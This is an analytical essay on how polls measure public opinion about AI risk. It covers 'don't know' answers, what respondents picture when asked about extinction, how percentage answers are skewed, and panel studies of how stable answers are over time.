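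Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025), in *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*, argue that some of these people are silent because they don't feel entitled to speak. They take the idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. People expect someone with a doctorate to have opinions and listen to those opinions with respect, which gives that person a reason to follow public affairs and learn the vocabulary. That person is also more likely to have the power to act on an opinion. Someone who left school early gets less of this encouragement, finds the language of politics frustrating, and concludes that politics is for others. Over a lifetime these experiences become a habit of speaking up or staying out. Such a habit would show in a survey about AI governance, which is written in the language of researchers.

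Binst and colleagues tested this on Eurobarometer surveys, which the European Commission runs across the European Union. The main one, from 2019, had 27,382 respondents and four questions about AI governance. People were more likely to give an opinion if they held a higher social position, placed themselves in a higher class, thought politicians listened to them, felt able to understand politics and science, or were familiar with science and technology. Respondents whose view was missing from the list could answer "none" or "other", so they did not have to choose "don't know".

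These results fit the argument but don't prove it. People who feel able to understand science may also know more about AI, and answers collected at one time can't separate people who keep their opinions to themselves from people who have none. The American experiments on obscure bills make the argument less straightforward, because less educated people took sides more readily there until they were offered a no-opinion option. Low status may make people reluctant to admit ignorance when a question lacks that option, but quick to choose it when it is offered. If so, the format of a question affects whose opinions a poll counts.

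Researchers often treat "don't know" answers as missing data and delete them. Binst and colleagues cite one study of attitudes to AI whose sample shrank from 27,901 to 16,672, a loss of 40%. Suppose that half of a country's adults have degrees, and that 10% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates say "don't know" about an AI bill. Of those who answer, 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support it. With the "don't knows" deleted, support is 68%, and non-graduates supply only 40% of the answers. Weighting non-graduates back up to half lowers support to 65%, but this assumes that those who said "don't know" have the same views as those who answered. The distortion is small when groups agree. On the federal or state question, among those who chose, 79% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans preferred the federal government, so deleting the unsure hardly changes the result, even though more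 Republicans than Democrats were unsure.

Leaving out people who answer "don't know" can reverse a trend. Suppose that 40% of people support a bill one year, 20% oppose it and 40% don't know. A year later, 45% support it, 35% oppose it and 20% don't know. Support has risen by 5 points among the whole public, but it has fallen from 67% to 56% among people with an opinion. Supporters could truthfully quote the rise and opponents the fall, and readers could spot the omission only if the pollster had published the share who didn't know.

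## What people have in mind when asked about AI catastrophe

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both say yes when a pollster asks whether AI could cause human extinction. The poll counts them as having the same opinion, but Ruth is picturing a system that its makers can no longer switch off, while Daniel is picturing a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help design a virus. If they were writing a bill on AI testing, Ruth would want testers to check whether a model stops when ordered to, and Daniel would want them to check how it answers users' questions about biology.

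People may also have different time frames in mind. In early 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without saying by when, and 17% answered "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults that April and did set time limits. It estimated that 9% of the public thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The two pollsters offered different answer options, so the time limits may not account for the whole gap. Still, someone who expects AI to cause human extinction in 300 years could truthfully answer "very likely" to YouGov's question and "not at all likely" to both of Rethink Priorities' questions.

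The word "concerned" is just as ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that people may use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Almost anyone could be very concerned in the second sense. In the same survey, an estimated 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Headlines can add to the ambiguity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published the same day, used the word "fear" for what was probably the same result.

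### How to find out what people picture

An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words, and coders then sort the answers into categories. It doesn't suggest any answers, but many people write only a few words. A follow-up probe comes after an ordinary question. For example, the pollster might ask people who say they are concerned what they had in mind when they answered. Zaller and Feldman's interviewers used probes of this kind in 1987.

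In a think-aloud interview, the respondent says whatever comes to mind while reading the question and choosing an answer. Ruth might say, "Extinction, so everybody dead. I don't know about everybody. But they can't control these things, can they? Somewhat concerned." An interviewer would learn that she doubted everybody would die and answered a related question about control instead. These interviews are slow, so researchers usually do only a few dozen. They can learn the different ways people interpret the question, but they need a larger survey to find out how common each interpretation is.

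Researchers can also describe a concrete situation and ask what might go wrong. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) did this with scenarios about everyday uses of AI. Participants named a wide range of risks, although earlier work had suggested that many people know of only a few. So a two-word answer to an open question is weak evidence that the person has nothing else in mind.

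Vague questions are a problem in surveys of experts too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in a survey of AI researchers because it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the centre asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI and got a very different picture from surveys that ask for the odds of extinction. The two sets of results are compatible, since someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about surveillance.

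### First thoughts about AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology comes to mind when they first think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Images and videos followed at 7%, and generative AI and language models at 6%. The published categories add up to 61%, so nearly four in ten people gave a rarer answer or none that fitted a category.

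This question was about AI in general and asked for a technology, so answers such as "war" or "losing my job" would not have fit. It therefore can't show what people imagine when a pollster mentions catastrophe. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT when asked about AI may well think of *The Terminator* when asked about extinction from AI.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that films supply the public's images of losing control of AI, and that the killer robots and heroes in them make the danger seem unreal. This is plausible, but their surveys tested messages and concerns, and the paper reports no question about what people pictured.

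A pollster's description of AI can also shape what people imagine. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities left out that description and got 48%. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's phrase may have led people to imagine a hostile machine. The phrase probably explains only part of the gap, because Rethink Priorities also used a scale with more options and drew its sample from Prolific, whose members tend to know AI better than other Americans do.

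### What people said in 2023 and 2024

Three surveys used different formats to ask which threats were most likely to wipe out humanity. The American figures come from Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll. The others come from *British public perception of existential risks*, a report for the same organisation in which Elsey and Moss (2024) surveyed 1,452 British adults and compared their answers with an earlier YouGov poll.

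| Format | Nuclear war or weapons | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from a list (US, 2023) | 42% | 8% | 4% |
| Up to three choices from a list (Britain, 2023) | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| Three answers in the respondent's own words (Britain, 2024) | 42% | 37% | 9% |

More than 4% of Americans may have thought AI could cause extinction, because someone who put nuclear war slightly ahead of AI had to leave AI out.

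In the two British surveys, people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, whereas YouGov's respondents picked about two each from a list. That should have raised every percentage in the later, open-ended survey. Climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%, but AI fell by almost half. Elsey and Moss offer two explanations. Many people may never think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down, and feel reassured that it is a respectable answer when they see it listed. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, the list creates a consideration in the first case and makes people more willing to voice one in the second. A follow-up question asking people who ticked AI whether they had thought of it before could help to separate the two explanations.

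Even the 9% did not necessarily have the same thing in mind, because the coders put every mention of robots or AI into one category. That category could include both "AI taking over" and "AI used in war".

Rethink Priorities came closer to people's reasoning when it studied responses to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The statement, signed by many prominent AI researchers and executives, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. From a poll of US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

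For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers. Two researchers coded the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, and could assign each explanation to several categories.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
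| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

A person can put other priorities first, or think that AI is not yet a threat, and still believe that AI could one day kill everyone. About 8% gave both reasons, so half of those who disagreed (36% + 22% − 8%) gave at least one. One respondent wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", which rejects the comparison but doesn't rule out extinction. Another thought governments would use AI against their own people and saw that as a greater danger than rogue AI. The 26% is therefore not the share of Americans who think extinction from AI is impossible.

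Some of the other reasons rested on beliefs about how AI works. Several people argued that a machine can only do what its programmers tell it, a belief that also appeared in the tests of what people know about chatbots.

These explanations are limited evidence. The sample was unweighted and came from Prolific, and Rethink Priorities warns that people may have made up their reasons afterward. More importantly, the researchers coded only the explanations of people who disagreed. Those who agreed often just repeated that AI was risky. So we learn a fair amount from the study about what the minority had in mind, but hardly anything about the majority, whose answers advocates quote.

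### Misuse, machines acting alone and lost jobs

When people talk about AI without being asked about extinction, they mostly raise more immediate problems. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers between 23 March and 3 April. When asked how they felt about AI, they most often worried about a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few said, unprompted, that even the people who build AI don't seem to be in control of it.

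The same survey suggests how much a specific example can affect answers. People mostly opposed AI in war when the question was general. When they heard that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality supported it. The example may not explain the whole difference, because the general question followed an account of Anthropic refusing to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons, and the specific one presented AI's speed as an achievement. Still, a pollster who asked only one of these questions would have reached a different conclusion about public support for AI in war depending on which one they chose.

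For Anthropic (2026), YouGov instead gave 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms in November and December 2025 and asked which worried them. Job loss worried 64%, losing the ability to think for oneself 56%, and misinformation 52%. No other harm worried a majority, and each of the 20 worried at least a quarter, so the figure for AI "going rogue" must be between 25% and 50%. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI going rogue did. Anthropic is a frontier lab with an interest in the subject, but its results agree with what people told Slingshot.

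Those surveys predate September 2026, when extinction became a widely discussed topic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and millions of people learned that AI researchers debate the odds of extinction. A companion Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), discusses both rogue AI agents and people who use AI to make biological weapons, so a reader could come away with Ruth's picture, Daniel's or both. Later that month, CNN's *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described parents who wondered whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up. A parent who has read that article may have a time frame in mind even when a pollster doesn't mention one.

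No pollster appears to have published open-ended answers about extinction since then. The best substitute is a question that makes people choose. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% must overlap with the 73% in the same poll who were concerned about human survival:

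smallest possible overlap = 73% + 52% − 100% = 25%

At least a quarter of all adults, and so at least a third of those concerned about survival, were more worried about human misuse than about machines acting alone. The true share is probably larger. A commentator who cites the 73% as fear of rogue AI is therefore attributing Ruth's view to many people who, like Daniel, worry more about misuse.

A forced choice exaggerates the division, because many people fear both. Earlier in September, CBS News asked separately about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and most Americans said they worried about this. The question was worded differently from the one in Anthropic's survey, so the CBS result can't show that this fear had grown since then.

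Pollsters can narrow what respondents imagine by defining their terms. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a late September poll in which the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette told 1,000 registered voters that superintelligent AI meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including science, strategy and persuasion. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The definition rules out a chatbot that makes mistakes, but it doesn't specify what would happen if humans lost control.

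"Control" can also mean something more personal. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes workers whose concern is how much control they have over what they do and produce. If a pollster asked such a person about "losing control to AI" without defining it, they might say yes with their job in mind. The users quoted in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) had darker futures in mind, in which people die out or live under total technological domination. Someone who dreads domination is very unlikely to tell a pollster that they are unconcerned about human survival, even though domination isn't extinction.

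### When the answer is a percentage

Pollsters sometimes ask for a number because words are vague. In *Words and numbers*, a study of 197 students, half of the medical students rated "a chance" at 5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and a quarter rated it at 3 or lower. Numerical answers can still give very different impressions, depending on which summary is reported. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by the end of the century. Its *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* puts the most common answer at around 1%, the median at 15% and the mean at 26%. From the same survey, a sceptic could report that the typical American sees a risk of 1%, and an advocate could report an average of 26%.

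One cause of high averages is the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in ordinary speech often means only that something might or might not happen. In the 1990s, several surveys asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and surprisingly many answered exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) traced the excess to people who wrote 50 to say they had no idea. It disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of filling in a blank.

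Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, tested whether people answer 50 when they don't know. They asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know. People who answered 50 were more likely than others to say they did not know, especially if they had less education or weaker skills with numbers.

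An invented example shows the damage. Suppose 30% of respondents write 50 because they have no idea about extinction from AI, and the other 70% give real estimates that average 5:

mean = 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 5 = 18.5

Suppose that 30 of 100 respondents answer 50% because they don't know, while 40 say 1%, 20 say 5% and 10 say 21%. The 70 with real estimates have a mean of 5% and a median of 1%. Including the other 30 raises the published mean to 18.5%, almost four times the mean among people with an estimate. The median rises by fewer percentage points, from 1% to 5%, but it would be 50% if more than half of the sample wrote 50 for "don't know".

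If 30% of Rethink Priorities' respondents had meant "don't know" by 50, then by the same formula the others would have averaged (26 − 15) ÷ 0.7, or about 16%. That many "fifty-fifty" answers would explain some of the high mean but leave much of it unexplained.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, tried to repair such data by redistributing the excess 50s across other values. This helps an analyst who needs a usable distribution, but it assigns numbers to people who may not have had one in mind. In a poll on extinction, counting the excess 50s as "don't know" would be more honest.

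The scale also causes a separate problem with small risks, because someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 can't say so in whole percentages. If half of a group with this belief rounded down to 0 and half rounded up to 1, their mean would be 0.5%, or 50 times what they believe. Errors near zero also push the average upward, since nobody can answer less than 0.

People who see no risk may also choose a percentage well above zero. In *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, a British experiment on how to describe antibody tests, respondents rated their future risk of catching the virus in words and then on a slider from 0% to 100%. Those who had chosen "no risk" gave a median of 12.5%. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance might likewise describe it as "no risk".

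People differ on whether 10% is alarming. Researchers interviewing members of the public for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information* asked what would count as a high risk of cancer over ten years. The answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, and more than half of the people were unclear about why they had chosen their number. When asked about AI, people may also repeat a number they have heard. In September 2026, Axios reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, so a cluster of answers at those values in a later poll might come from the news.

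Some researchers prefer to ask for frequencies. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* cites evidence that people express their beliefs more accurately that way, and asked some respondents how many slopes out of 100 would produce an avalanche. Because there is only one humanity, a similar question about AI catastrophe would require people to imagine 100 copies of it, which might confuse them more than a percentage does.

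Numbers from different surveys are comparable only if respondents were asked about the same event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 70% among 89 people who had just attended a Harvard event on the subject. The audience was unusual, and the question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction and assumed that AI development went ahead unimpeded, so the result can't sensibly be compared with a 15% median for extinction alone. A pollster who wants a usable figure should state the event and the date, publish the share who answered exactly 50, and ask respondents whether their number was an estimate or a guess.

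### A definite judgement without a definite picture

These answers still have some value. A passenger who has seen an airline skip its safety checks can refuse to fly without knowing which part of the plane will fail. Similarly, Ruth may have a firm view of the people who build AI without having a clear idea of how it could kill everyone.

Many Americans distrust AI companies and their leaders. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Slingshot Strategies quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI is an existential risk and asked whether people trusted Musk to manage it. A majority did not, and several respondents pointed out the contradiction in warning about AI while building it, which they could notice without a theory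 of how AI might escape control.

Trippenbach and colleagues go further and suggest that many people see AI as one part of a system that already works against them. If so, people who answer yes to a question about extinction may be expressing a grievance about jobs, prices and powerful companies. The evidence is indirect, because it rests on the finding that poorer people are more worried about AI and, in other research, more distrustful of institutions. But the idea fits their test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

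Such distrust could explain Ruth's yes to the testing bill, but it is a poor guide to what the testers should look for and no guide to whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%. A pollster could estimate how much of the concern comes from distrust by splitting the sample. Half of the respondents would say how concerned they were about very powerful AI built by private companies, and the other half about the same AI built by independent experts, whom 43% trusted in Anthropic's survey. Much lower concern about human survival in the second group would mean that many people had been judging the companies, while nearly equal concern would mean that they feared the AI itself.

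## Asking the same people again

Even if a pollster knew what Ruth was picturing, they would not know whether she would give the same answer a few months later. Most polls can't show whether individuals change their answers, because the pollster draws a new sample each time and can compare only the totals. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so that summer. The totals would be the same whether 3% had switched to that answer and nobody had switched away, or 20% had switched to it and 17% had switched away.

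Annenberg can tell these cases apart, because 1,241 people took part both times. The Annenberg Public Policy Center doesn't publish how many of them switched, but its margin of error gives a clue. The more that individuals move about, the less precisely a pollster can measure their average change:

share who switched ≈ *n* × (standard error)² ÷ design effect + (net change)²

The design effect allows for the precision lost through weighting, and was 1.67 in the summer survey. The net change among people interviewed twice was 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. With these figures, the formula estimates that about 27% of people switched, roughly 15% to "too little" and 12% away from it. This is a rough estimate, since the design effect for individual changes may differ from the published one, but the number of people who switched was probably many times larger than the net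 change.

### A panel from the 1950s

Converse based his doubts about public opinion on interviews in which University of Michigan researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that, on a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Nobody had interviewed members of Congress twice, but Converse inferred from their voting records that 18 in 20 would take the same side both times.

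Smith lists Converse's reasons for rejecting the idea that people switched answers because they had thought again. The totals had hardly moved, so the changes of mind in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost exactly. And if people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1960 answers should have resembled their 1958 answers more than their 1956 ones, but the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers just as well.

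Converse's explanation was a "black and white" model, in which some people hold fixed opinions and the rest answer at random. A third interview can test it. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. Those who did not switch include both people with fixed opinions and random answerers who happened to repeat themselves, so their 1960 answers should be partly predictable.

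Converse tested the model on a statement that government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted a correlation of 0 between the 1958 and 1960 answers of those who had switched, and 0.47 for the rest. (A correlation of 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and 1 means it predicts it perfectly.) The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other issues less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

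The fit is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that some people answer at random. The table compares two invented populations answering a yes/no question. The first follows Converse's model. In the second, half the people lean toward yes and half toward no, and everyone gives the answer they lean toward 80% of the time.

| | 36% never change, 64% toss a coin | Everyone leans 80% one way |
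|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer in the first two interviews | 68% | 68% |
| Of these, gave it again in the third | 76% | 76% |
| Of those who switched, repeated their second answer in the third | 50% | 50% |
| Gave the same answer in all four interviews | 44% | 41% |

With three interviews, the populations are identical on every measure, and Converse's test would confirm the black and white model in both. A fourth interview separates them by only 3 points. Converse's questions had five possible answers, so the real test could detect somewhat more than this one. But Converse dismissed people with leanings because he could explain the data without them, which does not show that they did not exist.

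Converse found better evidence in a smaller group, the people who had brought up an issue in their interviews without prompting. He checked how consistently they had answered the standard question about that issue. Their answers were much more stable than other people's, and nearly as stable as party loyalty. Everyone had heard the same question, so its wording cannot fully explain why other people's answers were unstable, although people who follow an issue may also find vague wording about it easier to interpret.

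### Correcting for error

Achen blamed vague questions for the inconsistency in the same three interviews. The error they cause pulls the correlation between two answers below the correlation between the opinions themselves. An analyst who knows the reliability of the question can undo this:

correlation between opinions = correlation between answers ÷ reliability

If the question is equally reliable both times, with a reliability of 0.50, and the answers correlate at 0.40, then the opinions correlate at 0.80 (0.40 / 0.50). Achen estimated the reliability from the panel itself, and the corrected correlations were high.

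Converse was persuaded by finding equal correlations over two years and four, but the same pattern would also appear if everyone had a fixed opinion and the questions were poor. Suppose 40% of a population have fixed opinions and 60% answer by tossing a coin, with both groups split evenly between yes and no. Every pair of interviews gives a correlation of 0.40. Because the correlation does not fall with time, an analyst applying the correction concludes that nobody's opinion has changed, sets the reliability at 0.40, and divides 0.40 by 0.40 to get a perfect correlation of 1. The analyst would then report that the public's opinions are completely stable, even though 60% of people have no opinion.

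The arithmetic is correct, but "error" here covers anything that makes an answer vary unpredictably, including having no opinion. Achen's argument that the questions are at fault therefore depends on the disputed finding that people's knowledge makes little difference to the size of this error.

Achen did have a good reply to the suspicion that people seemed stable only because they agreed with everything. On two questions about civil rights, someone with liberal views had to agree with one statement and disagree with the other. The same was true of foreign aid and isolationism. People's answers to each pair were related as their views would predict, and habitual agreement could not have produced that pattern. A panel on AI could do the same with one statement in favour of regulation and one against it.

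### Four months between answers about AI

Annenberg's two waves were about four months apart. Among people interviewed in both, the test-retest correlation was 0.64 for the effect they expected AI to have on the country over ten years, 0.55 for their view of new data centres in their area, 0.56 for how much they had heard about AI, and 0.66 for how often they used it.

*The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) provides figures from American and British election panels for comparison.

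| Question | Time between interviews | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country | About 4 months | 0.64 |
| New data centres in the area | About 4 months | 0.55 |
| Single questions on economic policy, US, 1976 | Within one election year | 0.56 on average |
| Single questions on economic policy, US, 1972–76 | 4 years | 0.43 on average |
| Single questions on economic policy, Britain, 1997–2001 | 4 years | 0.38 on average |
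| Which party people identify with, US | Usually 2 to 4 years | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Party identification is more stable over several years than the AI answers are over four months. But the AI answers are about as stable as Americans' answers about economic policy were during the 1976 campaign, even though the parties had been arguing over those subjects for decades. Dismissing the AI answers because a correlation of 0.64 is too low would mean dismissing most polling on taxes and health insurance as well.

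The 0.64 correlation may overstate how stable people's answers were, though. It comes from 1,089 people, 152 fewer than took part in both waves. The Annenberg report doesn't explain the difference, but about 9% of people were not sure in the spring and 8% in the summer, so the analysts probably left out everyone who was unsure at least once. Those are the people most likely to have given unstable answers if the survey had made them choose. If all 152 had answered at random, with the same spread of answers as everyone else, the correlation would have been about 0.56.

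Some of the instability reflects real changes of opinion. The 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres also appears among people interviewed twice, so it cannot be due to differences in who was sampled. By the same rough method as before, about 19% of people moved into opposition and 7% moved out of it. The correlation between spring and summer answers falls when some people move and others don't, as when a developer proposes a data centre in one town but not in the next. If everyone had moved one step toward opposition, the correlation would have been 1, because people's order from most to least in favour would have stayed the same.

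The result on how much people had heard about AI is informative because nobody can lack an opinion on it. Everyone has heard some amount, and that amount can't fall. Yet the share who said they had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%, and the correlation was only 0.56. Some people had no doubt heard much more by the summer. Others probably couldn't tell where "a moderate amount" ends and "a lot" begins, or thought the question was about recent weeks. Answers to a vague question can therefore be this unstable without any random group, which supports Achen's argument.

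### Two readings of 0.64

The correlation for AI's effect on the country has two simple interpretations, and they imply very different things about the public.

In the first, some people have a fixed expectation and the rest answer at random. If both groups have the same average and the same spread of answers, the overall correlation is the average of 1 for the fixed group and 0 for the random group, weighted by group size. A correlation of 0.64 then means that 64% of people have a fixed expectation and 36% answer at random.

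In the second, everyone has a fixed expectation and nobody answers at random, but the question measures those expectations imperfectly. Its reliability is 0.64, so 36% of the variation in answers is noise, and everyone's answers contain some of it. Ruth always expects AI to be slightly harmful on balance, but she answers "somewhat negative" one day and "equally positive and negative" the next.

The condition about equal spread matters because people with firm views tend to choose answers further from the middle, and their answers count for more in a correlation. If the stable group's answers had twice the variance of the random group's, a stable group of only 47% would produce a correlation of 0.64. So even if the first reading is right, 64% may not be the share of Americans with a real opinion.

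A third possibility is that the question works perfectly and many people changed their minds. Two interviews cannot distinguish between these three possibilities, because the analyst has only one number. More evidence can come from adding a third interview, asking several questions on the same subject, or checking who gives the unstable answers.

### A third interview

With three interviews, an analyst can separate changes of opinion from noise. The sociologist David Heise published the method in 1969. Call the correlation between the first and second interviews *r*12, and so on. Noise lowers every correlation by the same proportion, however far apart the interviews are, while real changes accumulate:

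*r*12 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2

*r*23 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3

*r*13 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

reliability = *r*12 × *r*23 ÷ *r*13

Suppose, as an invented example, that Annenberg asked its panel about AI's effect on the country a third time, four months after the summer wave, and the answers again correlated at 0.64 with those from the previous wave. How we should interpret this would depend on how well people's answers in the first wave predicted their answers in the third.

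| Correlation between first and third interviews | Reliability | Stability of opinions over 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

In the top row, nobody's opinion has changed, and all the instability in the answers is noise. In the bottom row, the question measures opinion well, and people have been changing their minds.

Heise's formula depends on three assumptions. The question has to be equally reliable each time, which might not hold if a public argument about AI pushed people's opinions further apart between interviews. The errors in different interviews must be unrelated, which they wouldn't be if people repeated answers they remembered. And how people's opinions change between the second and third interviews must not depend on their opinions in the first. This last assumption fails if people change their minds and then change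 back. If a frightening news story made Ruth more pessimistic in the summer and its effect had worn off by the autumn, the formula would count her sincere summer answer as noise.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the formula cannot show whether the noise comes from the respondents or the question. A population in which 64% have fixed opinions and 36% answer at random belongs in the top row, and so does one in which everyone has an opinion but the question is vague. A third interview would show whether Americans are changing their minds about AI, but not how many had formed an opinion in the first place.

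### Averaging several questions

In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued that researchers who judged people on single questions had been too quick to blame the public. Someone who misreads one question about economic policy probably won't misread the next in the same direction, so the errors partly cancel when a researcher averages several answers. The three found these averages far more stable than single answers, and took this as evidence that most people do have opinions on broad subjects.

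Freeder and colleagues found the same pattern. In a US panel from 1972 to 1976, answers to a single economic question correlated at 0.43 on average, while the average of four such questions correlated at 0.61. But they objected to the interpretation because averaging reduces random noise from any source. If Ruth draws on different considerations each time, averaging ten of her answers will also make them look steadier.

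An extreme example shows how misleading an average can be. Suppose half of the public has fixed opinions and answers all of ten questions on AI in the same direction, while the other half tosses a coin each time. On one question, the test-retest correlation is 0.50. On the average of all ten, the coin-tossers bunch together near the middle, since each of them gives about five answers in each direction. They now add hardly any variation, and the people with opinions dominate the result:

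correlation = 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

Half the people still had no opinion when the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.91, but a researcher who saw that rise might conclude that nearly everyone had one. Averages work very well for measuring the opinions of people who have them. To find out how many people do, the researcher has to look at different groups separately.

### Who gives the unstable answers

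Vague wording should make everyone's answers less stable, so if answers were unstable mainly among people who know little, that would suggest these people lack opinions. Earlier researchers had looked for this pattern using general quizzes about politics and got mixed results. In the 1972–1976 panel, the correlation between interviews for the four-question average rose only from 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth of the sample to 0.67 in the most knowledgeable fifth.

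Freeder and colleagues thought that these quizzes measured the wrong knowledge, so they looked at whether people could say which of two parties or candidates was further to the left on the issue in question. In the same panel, people who got this right on all four issues in both interviews had a correlation of 0.88 between interviews, compared with 0.36 for those who got none right. Across six American and British panels, the averages were 0.82 and 0.34. Asking more questions barely raised the correlation for the second group, though it should have if vague wording had been hiding clear opinions.

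The difference might have arisen because some people pay more attention to surveys in general. To check, the researchers compared each person's answers across issues, and found that they were still more stable on issues where the person knew the parties' positions. But people who knew where the parties stood and disagreed with their own party had unstable views on most issues, with exceptions including abortion and the legalisation of marijuana. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a typical policy issue.

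This is the strongest evidence for Converse's side of the argument, but it doesn't mean that the other 60% to 80% answer at random, since a correlation of 0.34 is still well above zero. It also doesn't show that knowledge makes opinions stable, because people who care about an issue may learn where the parties stand. And a person can give the same answer for years just by repeating the party's position.

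The test is hard to apply to AI. Freeder and colleagues used only panels from periods when the parties' positions were distinct, prominent and fairly constant, and it would be hard to argue that positions on frontier labs met all three conditions in 2026. A pollster could instead use a quiz about AI, and compare how stable answers are among people who know how a chatbot works and among people who think it looks up answers in a database. If the correlation of 0.64 turned out to be 0.85 in one group and 0.35 in the other, the first reading would be much more plausible. Similar correlations in both groups would be harder to interpret, because the quiz might have tested the wrong facts, as the political quizzes did.

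Annenberg could start with data it already has, by publishing the correlations separately for people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard little.

### Other panels on AI

Several research teams have asked the same people about AI more than once, mostly to find out what makes attitudes more positive or negative. They seldom report how often individuals change their answers.

Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues (2023), in *Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, surveyed 827 Finns in 2021 and again a year later. On scales from 1 to 7, the average for positive attitudes went from 4.20 to 4.15, and for negative attitudes from 3.80 to 3.74. The researchers say attitudes did not vary much over time, which is true of the averages. They give no test-retest correlation, but they do report that individuals' scores typically lay 0.43 points from their own two-year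 average for positive attitudes and 0.50 points for negative ones. If they used their software's standard calculation, the typical person moved by a little under one point, and the correlations were about 0.72 and 0.66. Another common calculation would put both correlations above 0.8.

Even the lower Finnish figures are slightly higher than Annenberg's, over an interval three times as long. But each Finnish score is an average of 8 or 12 questions, which cancels out much of the noise. The second survey also took place before ChatGPT existed, when people had less reason to change their minds. About a third of the original respondents did not return, and if people who drop out of a study about AI care less about the subject than those who stay, the panel's answers will look more stable than the public's are.

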